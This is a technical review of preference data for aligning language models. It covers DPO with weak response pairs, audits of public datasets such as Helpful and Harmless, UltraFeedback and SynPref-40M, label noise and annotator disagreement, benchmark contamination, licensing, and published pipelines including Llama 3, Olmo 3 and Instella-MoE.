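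Similarity may not be the only cause of displacement. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) lists other proposed explanations, including the initial SFT and limited model capacity. It also notes that DPO tends to lower scores in mathematics, where few responses are correct, so probability lost by the preferred response is likely to go to a wrong one. Razin and colleagues think that displacement is often benign in general instruction tuning, since DPO has worked well there.

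Some displacement is desirable when a student learns from weak pairs. The student already writes better than the chosen response, so it should shift probability towards good responses that appear in neither half of the pair. Whether it does depends on what the two weak responses have in common. The harm done by the 72B pairs is consistent with the explanations of both Geng and colleagues and Razin and colleagues, because the responses were better than the student's and may also have been too similar to each other.

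### Whether the chosen response matters more than the gap

*What Matters in Data for DPO?* appears to reach the opposite conclusion with the same 8B Tülu student, finding that DPO depends mainly on the quality of the chosen response. A reward model sorted the responses to each prompt into five quality tiers, and the experiment varied the chosen and rejected responses one at a time. These are some of the results with UltraFeedback prompts.

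| Chosen / rejected | AlpacaEval 2 (chat) | School mathematics | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO | 12.7 | 76.8 | 46.8 |
| Low / worst | 25.8 | 79.3 | 56.1 |
| High / worst | 30.9 | 79.5 | 61.3 |
| Best / worst | 36.5 | 80.4 | 62.2 |
| Best / high | 33.6 | 79.0 | 58.7 |

Raising the quality of the chosen response from low to best also widens the quality gap between it and the rejected response, so further datasets varied the two factors separately. Better chosen responses added 7.1 to 8.7 points on AlpacaEval 2 when the gap was nearly constant, while a wider gap added only 0.8 to 1.4 points when the chosen responses were identical.

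The low-over-worst pairs still improved the student on all three benchmarks in the table, as the delta learning hypothesis would predict. But when the prompts came from Open Assistant, a smaller dataset, the pairs lowered the student's score for following precise instructions from 74.3 to 66.5.

The theory in the two papers is also compatible. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* proves that, if the chosen and rejected responses are independent draws from distributions $\pi_c$ and $\pi_r$, the model that minimises the DPO loss is

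$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_c(y\mid x)}{\pi_r(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

If the reference model writes the rejected responses and $\beta$ is 1, then $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and $\pi_r$ cancel, and the trained model reproduces the chosen responses and can't exceed their quality. Using a weaker source of rejected responses removes this limit.

Suppose a good cooking answer mentions allergens, and the student mentions them 60% of the time. The chosen responses mention them 30% of the time and the rejected ones 20%. If the answers differ in no other way, the formula multiplies the student's odds of mentioning allergens by $(0.3/0.2)/(0.7/0.8)$, or 1.71, which raises its rate to 72%. SFT on the chosen responses would lower the rate to 30%, and so would DPO if the student had written the rejected responses itself. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the formula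 gives a rate above 99%, which resembles what happened with the bold headings.

The two papers mostly test different ranges of response quality. Geng and colleagues test whether chosen responses at or below the student's level can help at all, and find that they can if the rejected ones are clearly worse. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* compares better and worse chosen responses, and the gaps between its chosen and rejected responses may already have been wide enough that widening them added little. This can't be checked directly, because the paper's gaps are measured in a reward model's units, which don't convert to GPT-4o's five-point scale.

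The two papers disagree about whether chosen responses better than the student's own help further. Geng and colleagues found that they added little once the model writing them was as good as the student, while *What Matters in Data for DPO?* found continued gains. Part of the difference comes from measurement, since the gains in the second paper were largest on a chat benchmark that counts for only one eleventh of Geng and colleagues' average. Developers should therefore use better chosen responses if they can get them, and otherwise take the rejected responses from a weaker model rather than from the student.

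### The demonstrations behind the student

None of these experiments shows that demonstrations are unnecessary. Every student in Geng and colleagues' tests had already been through SFT or full instruction tuning, and so had the small models whose responses were used to make the preference pairs. The Tülu student's demonstrations included text by people and by GPT-4o. Geng and colleagues note that this may have reduced what further SFT could add, which is a caveat to their finding that DPO on responses from a 3B model helped more than SFT on responses from a 72B model. In Raghavendra and colleagues' experiments, DPO on pretrained models without SFT did little to improve mathematics performance, even with much better responses.

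The choice of demonstrations can also change how much the pairs help. In *Research in the Wild*, Geng and Lambert (2026) describe how the method was used to train the open model Olmo 3. They report that, of two SFT models, the one with the lower score can end up far ahead after DPO. They also list side effects of the pairs, including models that introduced themselves as ChatGPT or Qwen.

The cooking developer could start from an instruction-tuned model, have a 3B and a 1.5B model answer cooking questions, and train on the pairs without asking any cooks to label them. It would be safer to show cooks 200 of the pairs first. If they prefer the larger model's answer in 75% of them, the size rule is probably good enough to try. If they prefer it in 55%, the rule may be no better than chance, because the margin of error is about 7 percentage points.

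## What audits of public preference datasets find

Developers who reuse preference labels need to know how they were made, because "chosen" and "rejected" can stand for different judgements. For the Helpful and Harmless data, crowd workers chatted with Anthropic's models and picked one of two replies at every turn (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). For UltraFeedback, GPT-4 scored four responses to each prompt (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023, *UltraFeedback*). Specialists supplied much of the data for HelpSteer3-Preference, with software engineers, for example, working on the coding questions (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025, *HelpSteer3-Preference*). Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025, *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*) recruited people in five countries for Meta's Community Alignment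 dataset. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025, *Skywork-Reward-V2*) built the largest collection, SynPref-40M, by merging public pairs from more than 40 sources and then filtering and relabelling them, without adding new responses.

| Dataset | Size | Who or what judged | What they compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful and Harmless | 169,352 pairs | 115 crowd workers | Replies from Anthropic's models |
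| Stanford Human Preferences (SHP) | 385,000 pairs | Reddit voters | Comments written by people |
| UltraFeedback | 63,967 prompts, four responses each | GPT-4 | Responses from 17 models |
| Chatbot Arena (2024) | 34,269 pairs | Volunteers | Responses from two chatbots |
| PRISM | 27,172 comparisons | 1,500 people | Responses from 21 models |
| Community Alignment | 233,319 comparisons | 3,603 people in five countries | Four responses, most of them written to differ in values |
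| HelpSteer3-Preference | 40,476 pairs | Over 6,400 people, three to five per pair | Responses from 17 models |
| SynPref-40M | 40 million pairs, 26 million after curation | People and language models | Existing public pairs |

The instructions given to workers matter as much as who the workers are. For the harmlessness part of their data, Bai and colleagues asked workers to provoke the model and choose the more harmful reply, which then continued the conversation. The reply a developer wants labelled "chosen" is therefore the one the worker rejected. That reply is only the less harmful of the two, and it comes from a conversation the worker was steering towards harm. Bai and colleagues think this is probably not ideal for teaching good behaviour, and such replies would be even less suitable as demonstrations.

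### How often judges agree

Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowd workers on about 63% of roughly 320 comparisons from the Helpful and Harmless data, where guessing would give 50%. Bai and colleagues had selected the workers for how well they wrote rather than how well they labeled, and had let them decide what "helpful" meant.

If every pair has a better response and each of two judges independently finds it with probability $q$, they agree with probability $q^2+(1-q)^2$. Agreement of 63% corresponds to a $q$ of about 0.75, and the 77% that Stiennon and colleagues reached with their trained labellers corresponds to about 0.87. On these assumptions, about a quarter of the Helpful and Harmless labels would be wrong.

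Annotators disagree partly because one question asks them to judge two qualities at once. *Safe RLHF* (2023), which describes the method behind the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset, reports that crowd workers agreed 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety when they judged the two separately, but 61.65% when they gave a single overall preference. Separate labels are also easier to reuse. For example, the developer of a cooking assistant can use the helpfulness labels without adopting someone else's trade-off between helpfulness and safety.

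Filtering can produce much higher published agreement figures. Wang and colleagues report a weighted Cohen's kappa of 0.890 for HelpSteer3. This statistic measures agreement beyond chance, counts large disagreements as worse than small ones, and is 1 when agreement is perfect. But they calculated it after keeping only the three most similar judgements of each pair and discarding pairs where even those three were far apart. If five annotators score a pair +3, +2, +2, +1 and −2, where a positive score favours the second response, the filter removes the −2 and the label becomes +2.

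*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports a much lower kappa, 0.389, for the unfiltered annotations of HelpSteer2, an earlier dataset in the series, and 0.268 for another dataset, MultiPref. Part of the difference between HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 may be due to the task, because HelpSteer2's annotators rated responses separately instead of comparing them. Still, a high kappa on filtered data is poor evidence that a developer's own users would agree with the labels, or with one another.

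### Wrong labels and divided opinions

To find individual bad labels, which an agreement rate can't identify, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on the Helpful and Harmless dataset, each with the pairs in a different order. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, they report the gap between the chosen and rejected responses' scores, averaged across the ten models. In about 25% of the pairs, the rejected response scored higher on average, even though the models had been trained on the opposite label.

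GPT-4 mostly agreed with the models' judgments. On held-out pairs, it agreed with the original label for 95.6% of the 500 pairs with the highest average gap and for only 16.4% of the 500 with the lowest. It agreed with the label for 54.4% of pairs with a gap near zero, where the two replies may differ little in quality. In one such pair, a user wants help with a running routine, and the two replies are "What kind of running are you interested in?" and "Sure, what kind of program are you looking for?"

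Wang and colleagues then trained a new reward model on each tenth of the data. The two tenths with the lowest gaps produced models that did worse than guessing, the next two produced models that did about as well as guessing, and the other six were useful. Reversing the labels in the lowest two tenths made those pairs useful as well.

The 25% is best understood as the share of labels that conflict with the pattern in the rest of the data. If most of the crowd workers had made the same mistake, ten models trained on their labels would have learned it and flagged the correct labels as errors. GPT-4 might also make that mistake.

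Label smoothing is a gentler repair that requires no decision about which labels are wrong. It treats every label as having a probability $\alpha$ of being wrong. With $d$ for the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's, the loss becomes

$$-(1-\alpha)\log\sigma(d)-\alpha\log\sigma(-d).$$

If the smoothing parameter $\alpha$ is 0.1, the loss is lowest when the reward gap $d$ is $\log(0.9/0.1)$, or about 2.2. The loss rises beyond that point, so training doesn't push the reward model to become more certain. Without smoothing, a larger gap always lowers the loss. Wang and colleagues found that softened labels helped even on the tenth of the data with the clearest preferences, where ordinary training had driven the loss nearly to zero by learning surface patterns.

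Removing doubtful pairs can also help. *Two Minds Better Than One* (2025) compared reward models trained on the full Helpful and Harmless dataset with ones trained only on its most robust pairs. Reinforcement learning produced a better language model when the reward model was trained on the smaller set.

An unusual label may reflect a different opinion, but all of these repairs treat it as a mistake. Zhang and colleagues found real disagreement about which response was better in 39% of pairs in MultiPref, where four people judged each of 10,000 pairs, and in 24% of pairs in HelpSteer2. They read samples of the disputed pairs and recorded the causes, often more than one per pair. Length played a part in 38% of the MultiPref disputes and 44% of those in HelpSteer2. In one such dispute, the question was whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift, and the two answers were 356 and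 53 words long. Factual errors and other defects played a part in only 14% of the MultiPref disputes and 24% of those in HelpSteer2. Classifying the causes took judgement, and the readers agreed with one another only moderately well.

Standard reward models do not distinguish pairs that divide annotators from pairs on which they agree. Zhang and colleagues trained one on the majority labels from MultiPref. It gave its favoured response a 79% chance of being preferred when annotators had agreed, about the same when they had disagreed, and 66% when most of them had called the pair a tie. Training on every annotator's label separately lowered the model's confidence on all pairs but did not help it tell disputed pairs from agreed ones. A reward model that predicts a distribution of scores, based on a similar idea to the one Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed, was much better at telling them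 apart. Its AUROC, the chance of ranking a random disputed pair as more divisive than a random agreed one, was 0.16 higher than a standard model's.

When annotators disagreed because one of them missed an error, a team reusing the labels should have somebody who can check the facts relabel the pair. When they disagreed about length or format, relabelling would only replace one person's taste with another's. It seems better to drop those pairs or treat them as ties, and to ask the assistant's own users what they prefer.

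### Length, presentation and confidence

Annotators as a group tend to favour longer responses, though individuals differ a good deal. The effect also varies between datasets. Hauptvogel and colleagues' rule of choosing the longer response was barely better than chance on Helpful and Harmless. *Data Checklist* (2024) found that some of the usable information in SHP's pairs was available only through the difference in length between the two comments, but the pairs still contained usable information when length did not differ. A developer who kept only pairs of similar length would therefore lose part of the signal but could still train on the rest.

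Presentation is harder to control because it has no single measure. The RM-Bench benchmark includes hard cases in which the incorrect response is presented more attractively. In tests by Liu and colleagues, their earlier 27-billion-parameter reward model chose the correct response in only 42.1% of these cases and a 70-billion-parameter model from NVIDIA in 47.8%, both below the 50% expected from chance. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on the curated SynPref data scored 86.5%. The data doesn't fully explain this score, because a Qwen model of the same size scored 70.1% after training on the same pairs.

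A cooking assistant trained with one of the weaker reward models could learn to put headings and bold type around a wrong canning time. Confident wording carries a similar risk. Bai and colleagues told workers that "lying isn't helpful" but didn't expect them to check many facts, and the workers often preferred replies with broken web links. The reward models had the same weakness. They scored a fluent explanation of American presidential elections far above a response that admitted not knowing how the elections work, although the explanation put the total number of electors at 270. That is the number needed to win, and the total is 538.

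Using a language model as the judge replaces these biases with others. Wang and colleagues point out that GPT-4 favours its own responses and those of models trained to respond like it. UltraFeedback is vulnerable to this bias because GPT-4 is one of the 17 models whose responses it scores. Cui and colleagues included strong and weak models from the same family to try to keep any one style from being equated with quality. They also had GPT-4 score instruction following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness separately, with all four responses in view. A reward model trained on these separate scores and other public data predicted human choices between answers to web-search questions 65.2% of the time, compared with 62.0% when GPT-4's single overall score replaced the separate scores.

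Developers who want pairs still have to make them from the scores. According to *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), the usual version of UltraFeedback pairs the highest-rated response with a random one of the other three, much as the Tülu 3 data does.

### Votes as labels

Nobody who voted on the comments in SHP was asked to compare two of them. As *VPO* (2024) explains, a comment's score is its upvotes minus its downvotes, plus one. An early comment has longer to collect votes, so the dataset includes a pair only when the later comment has the higher score, according to *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*. (*Data Checklist* gives the times the other way round, which would defeat the purpose of the rule.)

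The timing rule deals with only one distortion. A comment can still win votes just because it is funny. A score of 3 against 2 also produces the same label as 400 against 10, although the first pair differs by a single vote. VPO keeps more information about the gap by turning the two scores into a probability that one comment is better, and training towards that probability instead of a yes-or-no label. It also uses at most five pairs from each post so that a few popular threads don't dominate.

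These weaknesses may help explain why half a million Reddit pairs added only 0.1 points in Ivison and colleagues' comparison. SHP can still be worth searching before a developer borrows labels from another subject, because its 18 forums include specialized ones such as AskBaking and AskEngineers. For a task about food, a developer could use the AskBaking votes, which have the same weaknesses but are at least on a related subject.

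### Whose preferences, and what they could choose

Bai and colleagues recruited mainly American workers for Helpful and Harmless, and when they reviewed the pool, they found that roughly 20 people had produced about 80% of the data. The published dataset doesn't identify which worker made which choice, so developers can't give less weight to the most prolific ones. PRISM and Community Alignment do record which annotator made each choice. PRISM is almost entirely in English, while 66% of the comparisons in Community Alignment are in other languages. Community Alignment also has at least ten annotators for each of 2,582 prompts, so developers can see where opinions differ before they reuse the labels.

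Two groups of annotators can also use the same scale differently. For HelpSteer3, one company supplied annotators for the general, scientific and coding questions, and another for the multilingual ones. The first group's judgements clustered around "better" and the second group's around a tie. Wang and colleagues suggest that the companies may have trained people differently, though the multilingual prompts may have been easier. A team that treats a score of 2 as twice as strong a preference as a score of 1 would build such habits into its reward model.

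Recruiting a more varied group of annotators solves only part of the problem, because people can only choose among the responses they see. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India about chatbot responses written to reflect different values. One scale ran from traditional and religious values to secular ones, and another from economic and physical security to personal autonomy. People within each country differed widely. The English responses of 21 language models all fell towards the secular and autonomous ends, and matched only 41% of the human preferences.

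Preference datasets can lack responses that reflect some people's values. When four responses were sampled from a model in the ordinary way, at least one reflected traditional values only 15% of the time, averaged across models. Similarly, if vegetarians had to choose between two chicken recipes for a cooking dataset, their choices would be genuine but of no use for training a vegetarian assistant.

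To address this, Zhang and colleagues asked one model for four responses at once and told it to make them represent diverse values. The share of sets with at least one traditional response rose from 15% to 60%. They then used prompts from PRISM, had GPT-4o label the responses according to one value at a time, and trained Llama models on the labels. Models trained on PRISM's original responses barely moved towards the intended value, winning about half of their comparisons with the model before fine-tuning, while those trained on the varied responses won around 70% to 90%. GPT-4o also judged these comparisons, so the win rates measure how learnable its labels were, not how satisfied any real group of users would be.

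If none of the responses in an existing dataset resembles what the new users want, relabelling them cannot fix the problem, so the team has to generate new ones.

### Test questions in the training data

A public preference dataset may contain questions that a developer later uses as a test. UltraFeedback, built by Cui and colleagues, includes every question from TruthfulQA, a standard test of whether a model repeats common misconceptions. A higher TruthfulQA score after training on UltraFeedback is therefore weak evidence of greater truthfulness unless somebody removed those questions first. This caveat applies to the increase from 46.8 to 62.2 that *What Matters in Data for DPO?* reports with UltraFeedback prompts.

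For SynPref-40M, Liu and colleagues removed every pair that shared a run of 13 words or word pieces with a benchmark prompt. They then searched both prompts and responses for runs as short as five, used a language model to dismiss matches that were just common phrases, and found no further contamination. This method is sound for finding copies but would miss reworded questions.

A benchmark can also favour a dataset even if they share no questions. In the original RewardBench, GPT-4 decided which response was correct for some of the difficult chat prompts. Wang and colleagues argue that this favours reward models trained on GPT-4's labels. They also note that the correct answers to RewardBench's mathematics problems were in one format and the incorrect ones in another, so a reward model could score well by recognising the format. Testing on a few hundred fresh comparisons from the target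 task avoids both problems.

### Licences and commercial models' outputs

Helpful and Harmless has a permissive licence that allows commercial use, and so does HelpSteer3, which NVIDIA released under CC-BY-4.0. But Wang and colleagues warn that OpenAI's terms of use can limit some commercial uses of UltraFeedback because GPT-4 made its labels. Some of UltraFeedback's responses also come from GPT-4, ChatGPT and Google's Bard.

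To keep HelpSteer3 free of such terms, Wang and colleagues sampled responses only from models whose terms allowed commercial use, and made a separate agreement with Mistral for two of them. When a prompt was a longer conversation with ChatGPT, they replaced ChatGPT's earlier replies with text from those models. They also forbade annotators to use language models.

Over 99% of the pairs in SynPref-40M contain prompts or responses written by language models. Liu and colleagues built it only from sources whose licences permit redistribution, and they keep a record of each licence. But permission to redistribute a dataset does not necessarily include permission to train a commercial model on another company's outputs, so a team has to check both. Generating new responses with an open model would remove the doubt about the responses, but Liu and colleagues tried something similar and found it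 too expensive at that scale.

### Relabelling with people and models

SynPref-40M is also the largest published attempt to correct reused preference labels. Liu and colleagues started with about 80,000 pairs. For each pair, language models generated notes on the type of task, how controversial it was and what a good response should do. Human annotators then used these notes to judge the pair. They could consult search engines and other language models but had to make the final decision themselves.

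The next step was to find more pairs like those the current reward model got wrong. If $p$ is the probability the reward model gives to the correct choice, the number of similar pairs retrieved from the unchecked pool was

$$k=\begin{cases}8 & \text{if } p\le 0.5,\\ \lceil 8(1-p)\rceil & \text{if } p>0.5,\end{cases}$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. A mistake brought in eight new pairs, a hesitant correct answer ($p=0.7$) brought in three, and a confident one ($p=0.95$) brought in one. Language models labelled the new pairs with similar human-labelled examples in front of them, and Liu and colleagues retrained the reward model. After eight rounds they had about a million pairs. They processed the remaining tens of millions without further human work, by checking the original labels against their reward models and sending conflicts to language models.

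In an early version of the project, adding 12 million uncurated pairs to the initial data did not improve the reward model. But 290,000 curated pairs were enough for an 8-billion-parameter model to beat the best earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters.

In a test of the first round, filtering the added pairs with language models alone raised the average benchmark score by 0.1, while human curation raised it by 2.3. A second test varied what was available to the human annotators.

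| Training data | Average score |
|---|---|
| Initial data only | 71.0 |
| Plus pairs judged from the conversation and responses alone | 71.4 |
| Plus pairs judged with notes on the task | 72.1 |
| Plus pairs judged with notes, search and other tools | 74.2 |

Asking people to look again without help produced little gain. Most of the gain came from telling them what to look for and letting them check facts, which the crowd workers behind Helpful and Harmless mostly did not do. Liu and colleagues compared the three conditions on different sets of pairs, and the differences between those sets alone could account for a gap of up to 0.6 points.

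Language models alone matched 75% of the verified objective labels and 63% of the verified subjective ones. People without tools matched 81% and 76%, and language models guided by similar human examples matched 93% and 84%. People using language models had produced the verified labels, so the comparison somewhat favours methods that resemble that process.

The pipeline discarded about 14 million pairs. When Liu and colleagues reversed the labels on these pairs and added them back, the largest model's average score rose from 85.8 to 88.6. They call this result purely empirical and did not check the reversed pairs closely.

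This kind of curation suits questions with a correct answer, which make up about three quarters of the collection. Annotators prioritized objective, uncontroversial pairs and dropped those they could not decide, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that minority preferences may be underrepresented as a result. Information seeking and coding account for over 70% of prompts and creative writing for only 4.1%, so someone training a model to write vivid fiction would rely mostly on preferences about other tasks.

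### Choosing between datasets

A small preference dataset that suits the task can train a better reward model than a much larger one that doesn't. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) trained reward models on four public datasets and found that 10,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF produced a higher score on RewardBench than 140,000 from Helpful and Harmless. With a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, UltraFeedback gave the best results on chat, Helpful and Harmless the best on reasoning, and PKU-SafeRLHF the best on safety, regardless of the number of pairs. Using more pairs from the same dataset often didn't improve scores and sometimes lowered them.

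One paper proposes three measurements for comparing datasets. The first is how much accuracy improves when the number of pairs doubles. If 10% of a dataset gives nearly the same accuracy as the whole, a team can use only that portion and put the savings toward its own labels.

Noise invariance, the second, is how much accuracy reward models keep when some labels are deliberately reversed. Shen and colleagues reversed 30% of them, and in most cases the models kept over 90% of their best accuracy. Random errors, unlike consistent bias, average out and mainly reduce confidence. If 80% of people prefer response A and 30% of labels are then reversed at random, A still wins $0.8\times0.7+0.2\times0.3$, or 62%, of the comparisons, but the fitted reward gap shrinks from 1.39 to 0.49. In *Secrets of RLHF*, Wang and colleagues did find harm from suspect pairs, but they trained on those pairs alone,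 with no correct majority to outweigh them.

When trained on Helpful and Harmless with noisy labels, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 reward model kept 78.9% of its best accuracy. If that best was around 70%, which is typical for this dataset, accuracy fell to only about 55%, not far above guessing.

The third measurement is how similar the two responses in each pair are. Shen and colleagues compared embeddings of the responses and found many more near-duplicates in Helpful and Harmless than in UltraFeedback. Selecting dissimilar pairs helped their smallest reward model (350 million parameters) but made little difference to larger ones. Similarity may matter more for DPO, because Razin and colleagues found that training on similar pairs can make the chosen response less likely.

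None of the three shows whether a dataset suits a new task. Cui and colleagues came closer by training one reward model on UltraFeedback alone and another on UltraFeedback plus three human-labelled datasets, then testing how often each predicted people's choices.

| Training data | Helpful dialogue | Summaries | Reddit votes | Web-search answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 66.7% | 66.8% | 68.4% | 65.1% |
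| UltraFeedback and three human datasets | 71.0% | 74.0% | 73.7% | 65.2% |

Accuracy rose by 4 to 7 points on the first three tests, which came from the same sources as the added data, but by only 0.1 on web-search answers, which were in neither training set. Cui and colleagues take this as evidence that UltraFeedback transfers well. It is also evidence that the human labels transfer poorly, since adding hundreds of thousands of judgements about dialogue, summaries and forum posts barely improved the reward model's accuracy on web-search answers.

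The cooking developer can run the same test cheaply by training a small reward model on 10,000 pairs from each candidate dataset and checking which model best predicts the choices of some cooks. Distinguishing 71% accuracy from 68% would take a few thousand comparisons.

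## What published training pipelines show

Released models are weaker evidence than experiments because their developers usually change the prompts, responses, starting model and training settings together. Readers can't tell how much the preference data contributed unless the developer also publishes a controlled comparison, and few do. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of what developers disclose, finds only a vague reference in Llama 4's model card to classifiers that help select high-quality prompts and responses. In *Instella-MoE Technical Report*, Liu, Ranjan and colleagues (2026) list GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 among the models whose data and methods remain closed, and add that most models with downloadable weights come with only part of their training recipe. The useful evidence therefore comes from a few projects that publish their data and intermediate models, and their models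 are all much smaller than the leading systems.

### Llama 2 and Llama 3

Meta's pipeline for the Llama 2 chat models was an early one that started with demonstrations and then relied heavily on human judgements. According to *Llama 2* (2023), many of the demonstrations available from third parties were too uniform and of too low quality, especially for dialogue. To check the quality of their own data, Meta's researchers compared 180 human-written responses with samples from the model. Any team can run this check cheaply to decide whether to buy more written demonstrations. *IterAlign* (2024) reports that the chat models used over a million human annotations.

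For Llama 3, Meta collected new preference labels in every round of training. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes sampling two responses to each prompt from two different models, which could differ in training data and in strengths such as coding. Part of the data ranks three responses, with the edited one first, the chosen one second and the rejected one last. The edited response is also a demonstration, produced as a by-product of the comparison. Participants in the DITTO study similarly produced demonstrations by correcting drafts.

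Meta trained the Llama 3 reward model on all the preference labels collected so far, after removing pairs with similar responses. For DPO, it used only the latest batches, presumably because the older pairs were off-policy for the current model.

### Olmo 3 and the quality gap

The Allen Institute for AI published much more about Olmo 3, a December 2025 family of models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. The Think models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the Instruct models answer directly. Both went through SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning that relied partly on programs to check the answers.

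The preference data for the Think models follow the size rule of Geng and colleagues and use no judge. For each of 200,000 prompts, Qwen3 32B wrote the chosen response and Qwen3 0.6B wrote the rejected one. To test how useful the chosen responses were without the contrast, the developers trained one copy of a 7-billion-parameter SFT model on the chosen responses alone and another with DPO on the pairs. The table gives the average over ten benchmarks and three of the individual scores.

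| Model | Average | AIME 2025 (mathematics) | LiveCodeBench (coding) | IFEval (precise instructions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B, which wrote the chosen responses | 83.2 | 71.0 | 89.6 | 87.4 |
| Qwen3 0.6B, which wrote the rejected ones | 35.1 | 15.2 | 34.4 | 62.3 |
| Olmo 7B after SFT | 70.3 | 58.8 | 67.0 | 79.7 |
| Further SFT on the chosen responses | 64.5 | 52.8 | 55.1 | 76.0 |
| DPO on the pairs | 72.9 | 66.3 | 72.6 | 75.2 |

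Further SFT lowered all ten scores. DPO raised seven and lowered three, with the largest loss in following precise instructions.

In Geng and colleagues' experiments, the chosen responses often came from models weaker than the student. In the Olmo experiment, the model that wrote them beat the student on every benchmark, yet training the student to imitate them still made it worse. The Olmo developers suspect that the student had already learned from better demonstrations. This is plausible because many of the earlier demonstrations in coding and instruction following had passed an automatic check, while the chosen responses were filtered for topic and for statements about the model's identity but not checked for correctness. The comparison can't rule out other causes, such as poorly chosen settings for the extra round of SFT.

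After reinforcement learning, a model that had been through DPO still scored higher on average than one that had skipped it (74.1 against 71.9), though these figures come from single runs. DPO also raised the share of competition problems that the model solved at least once in 32 attempts. The developers take this as a sign that DPO extended what the model could do, but it may equally have made rare successes more common. If a model already solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, raising that rate to one in fifty increases the chance of at least one success in 32 attempts from 3% to 48%.

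The 7-billion-parameter Think model was trained on about 2.27 million demonstrations before preference training began, roughly eleven for every preference pair. Most of the reasoning in these demonstrations came from other models, including QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, so the developers had replaced human writing but still relied on demonstrations.

They also trained some models by reinforcement learning straight after pretraining, without SFT or preference pairs. On about 13,300 mathematics problems with known answers, the model improved sharply within the first few hundred steps. But the last stage of its pretraining had included a lot of written-out reasoning. An earlier version with too little of that material did not learn to reason at greater length under the same training. The demonstrations were therefore in the pretraining data, where a developer who downloads a "pretrained" model may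 not notice them.

### When every response is good

For the Instruct models, the developers first tried to update the method behind Tülu 3's preference data by using a newer judge, GPT-4.1, and stronger models to write the responses. The new dataset was no better than their old one. They concluded that nearly all the responses were now good, so the chosen and rejected ones hardly differed, and they began making the rejected responses worse.

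| Preference data | Average of nine benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None (after SFT) | 51.9 |
| Data made for the previous generation, OLMo 2 | 55.5 |
| Newer judge and stronger response models | 55.4 |
| The same, with weak models always included | 56.3 |
| The same, with the worst response always rejected | 57.4 |
| Size-rule pairs (Qwen3 32B over 0.6B) | 57.6 |
| Size-rule pairs and judged pairs together | 60.4 |

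The developers describe the two kinds of pair as complementary because using both works better than using either alone. However, about 70% of the combination's lead over the size-rule pairs alone comes from one set of reasoning tasks, BIG-Bench Hard. Without those tasks, the lead falls from 2.8 points to 1.0.

The final Instruct dataset has about 260,000 pairs. Roughly half follow the size rule, GPT-4.1 judged nearly all the rest, and 10,000 are longer conversations. Chat and logic-puzzle scores stopped improving after 75,000 to 100,000 pairs, while competition mathematics scores were still improving at that point. Adding coding prompts lowered the coding scores, so the subject of the prompts did not reliably predict which scores would improve. The developers compared nine mixtures by trial and error. A team that uses the dataset for one task might therefore do better with only part of it,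 but would have to find out which part.

Geng and Lambert, who worked on Olmo 3, say that the team behind SmolLM3, a small open model from 2025, used a similar setup. This shows that model builders find the approach practical, but the two teams may have influenced each other.

### Faults that the averages hide

Larger models tend to write longer answers, so training on size-rule pairs also teaches a model to do the same. In a fifth of the unfiltered size-rule pairs for Olmo 3 Instruct, the chosen response was at least 564 tokens longer than the rejected one. For the judged pairs, the figure was 538 tokens. For ordinary chat and longer conversations, the developers therefore kept only pairs whose responses differed in length by at most 100 tokens.

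The filter lowered some scores, particularly in mathematics, where long answers help. The developers accepted the lower scores because they nearly always preferred the shorter responses when they read them. After reinforcement learning, the model that gave shorter answers performed better. The developers suggest that the 7-billion-parameter model made better use of the roughly 8,000 tokens it had for each answer during that stage, although they didn't test this explanation separately.

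People found other faults by using the models. Geng and Lambert describe models that did better on tests for invented facts but seemed to invent more in use, and they appear to blame length bias. Some models introduced themselves as Qwen or ChatGPT, so the Olmo developers dropped pairs whose chosen response named another model. They left the rejected responses unfiltered because they thought a mistake there can supply a useful contrast. If only the rejected response claimed to be Qwen, training would push the student away from making that claim.

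A model that scores lower than another after SFT can score well above it after DPO, so a team that picks the best SFT model before trying DPO may discard the better starting point. To avoid this, the team would have to train several candidates through both stages, which takes more compute.

### The same pairs on another kind of model

Instella-MoE, which AMD's researchers described in September 2026, shows that reusing a good preference dataset can fail for reasons unrelated to the labels. It is a mixture-of-experts model. In most of its layers, a router sends each token to six of 64 small networks, called experts, and two more experts process every token. Only 2.8 billion of the model's 16 billion parameters are active for each token.

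Liu and colleagues trained it with DPO on 150,000 of the pairs made for Olmo 3 Think. The training loss looked normal, but the model became less accurate than it had been after SFT. The same procedure had not caused this problem in a dense model, which uses all of its parameters for every token.

They suspected load balancing, a mechanism that adjusts the router so that no expert is overloaded. Its settings suited pretraining, where each step changes the model much more than a DPO step does. In two DPO runs that differed only in whether load balancing was on, the top expert changed for 54% of tokens with it on and 5% with it off. With load balancing on, the model was in effect sending about half of its tokens to networks that had learned to handle other tokens.

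With load balancing off, DPO raised the average of twelve benchmarks from 71.6 to 72.7. The LiveCodeBench coding score rose from 48.7 to 53.4, and the score on a chat benchmark rose from 40.9 to 46.8. The score for following precise instructions fell from 81.5 to 77.1, as it had in the Olmo Think models trained on these pairs. Qwen3 32B follows such instructions far better than Qwen3 0.6B, so the quality gap between them should have raised the score. Neither team explains the fall, and both later used reinforcement learning to raise the score again.

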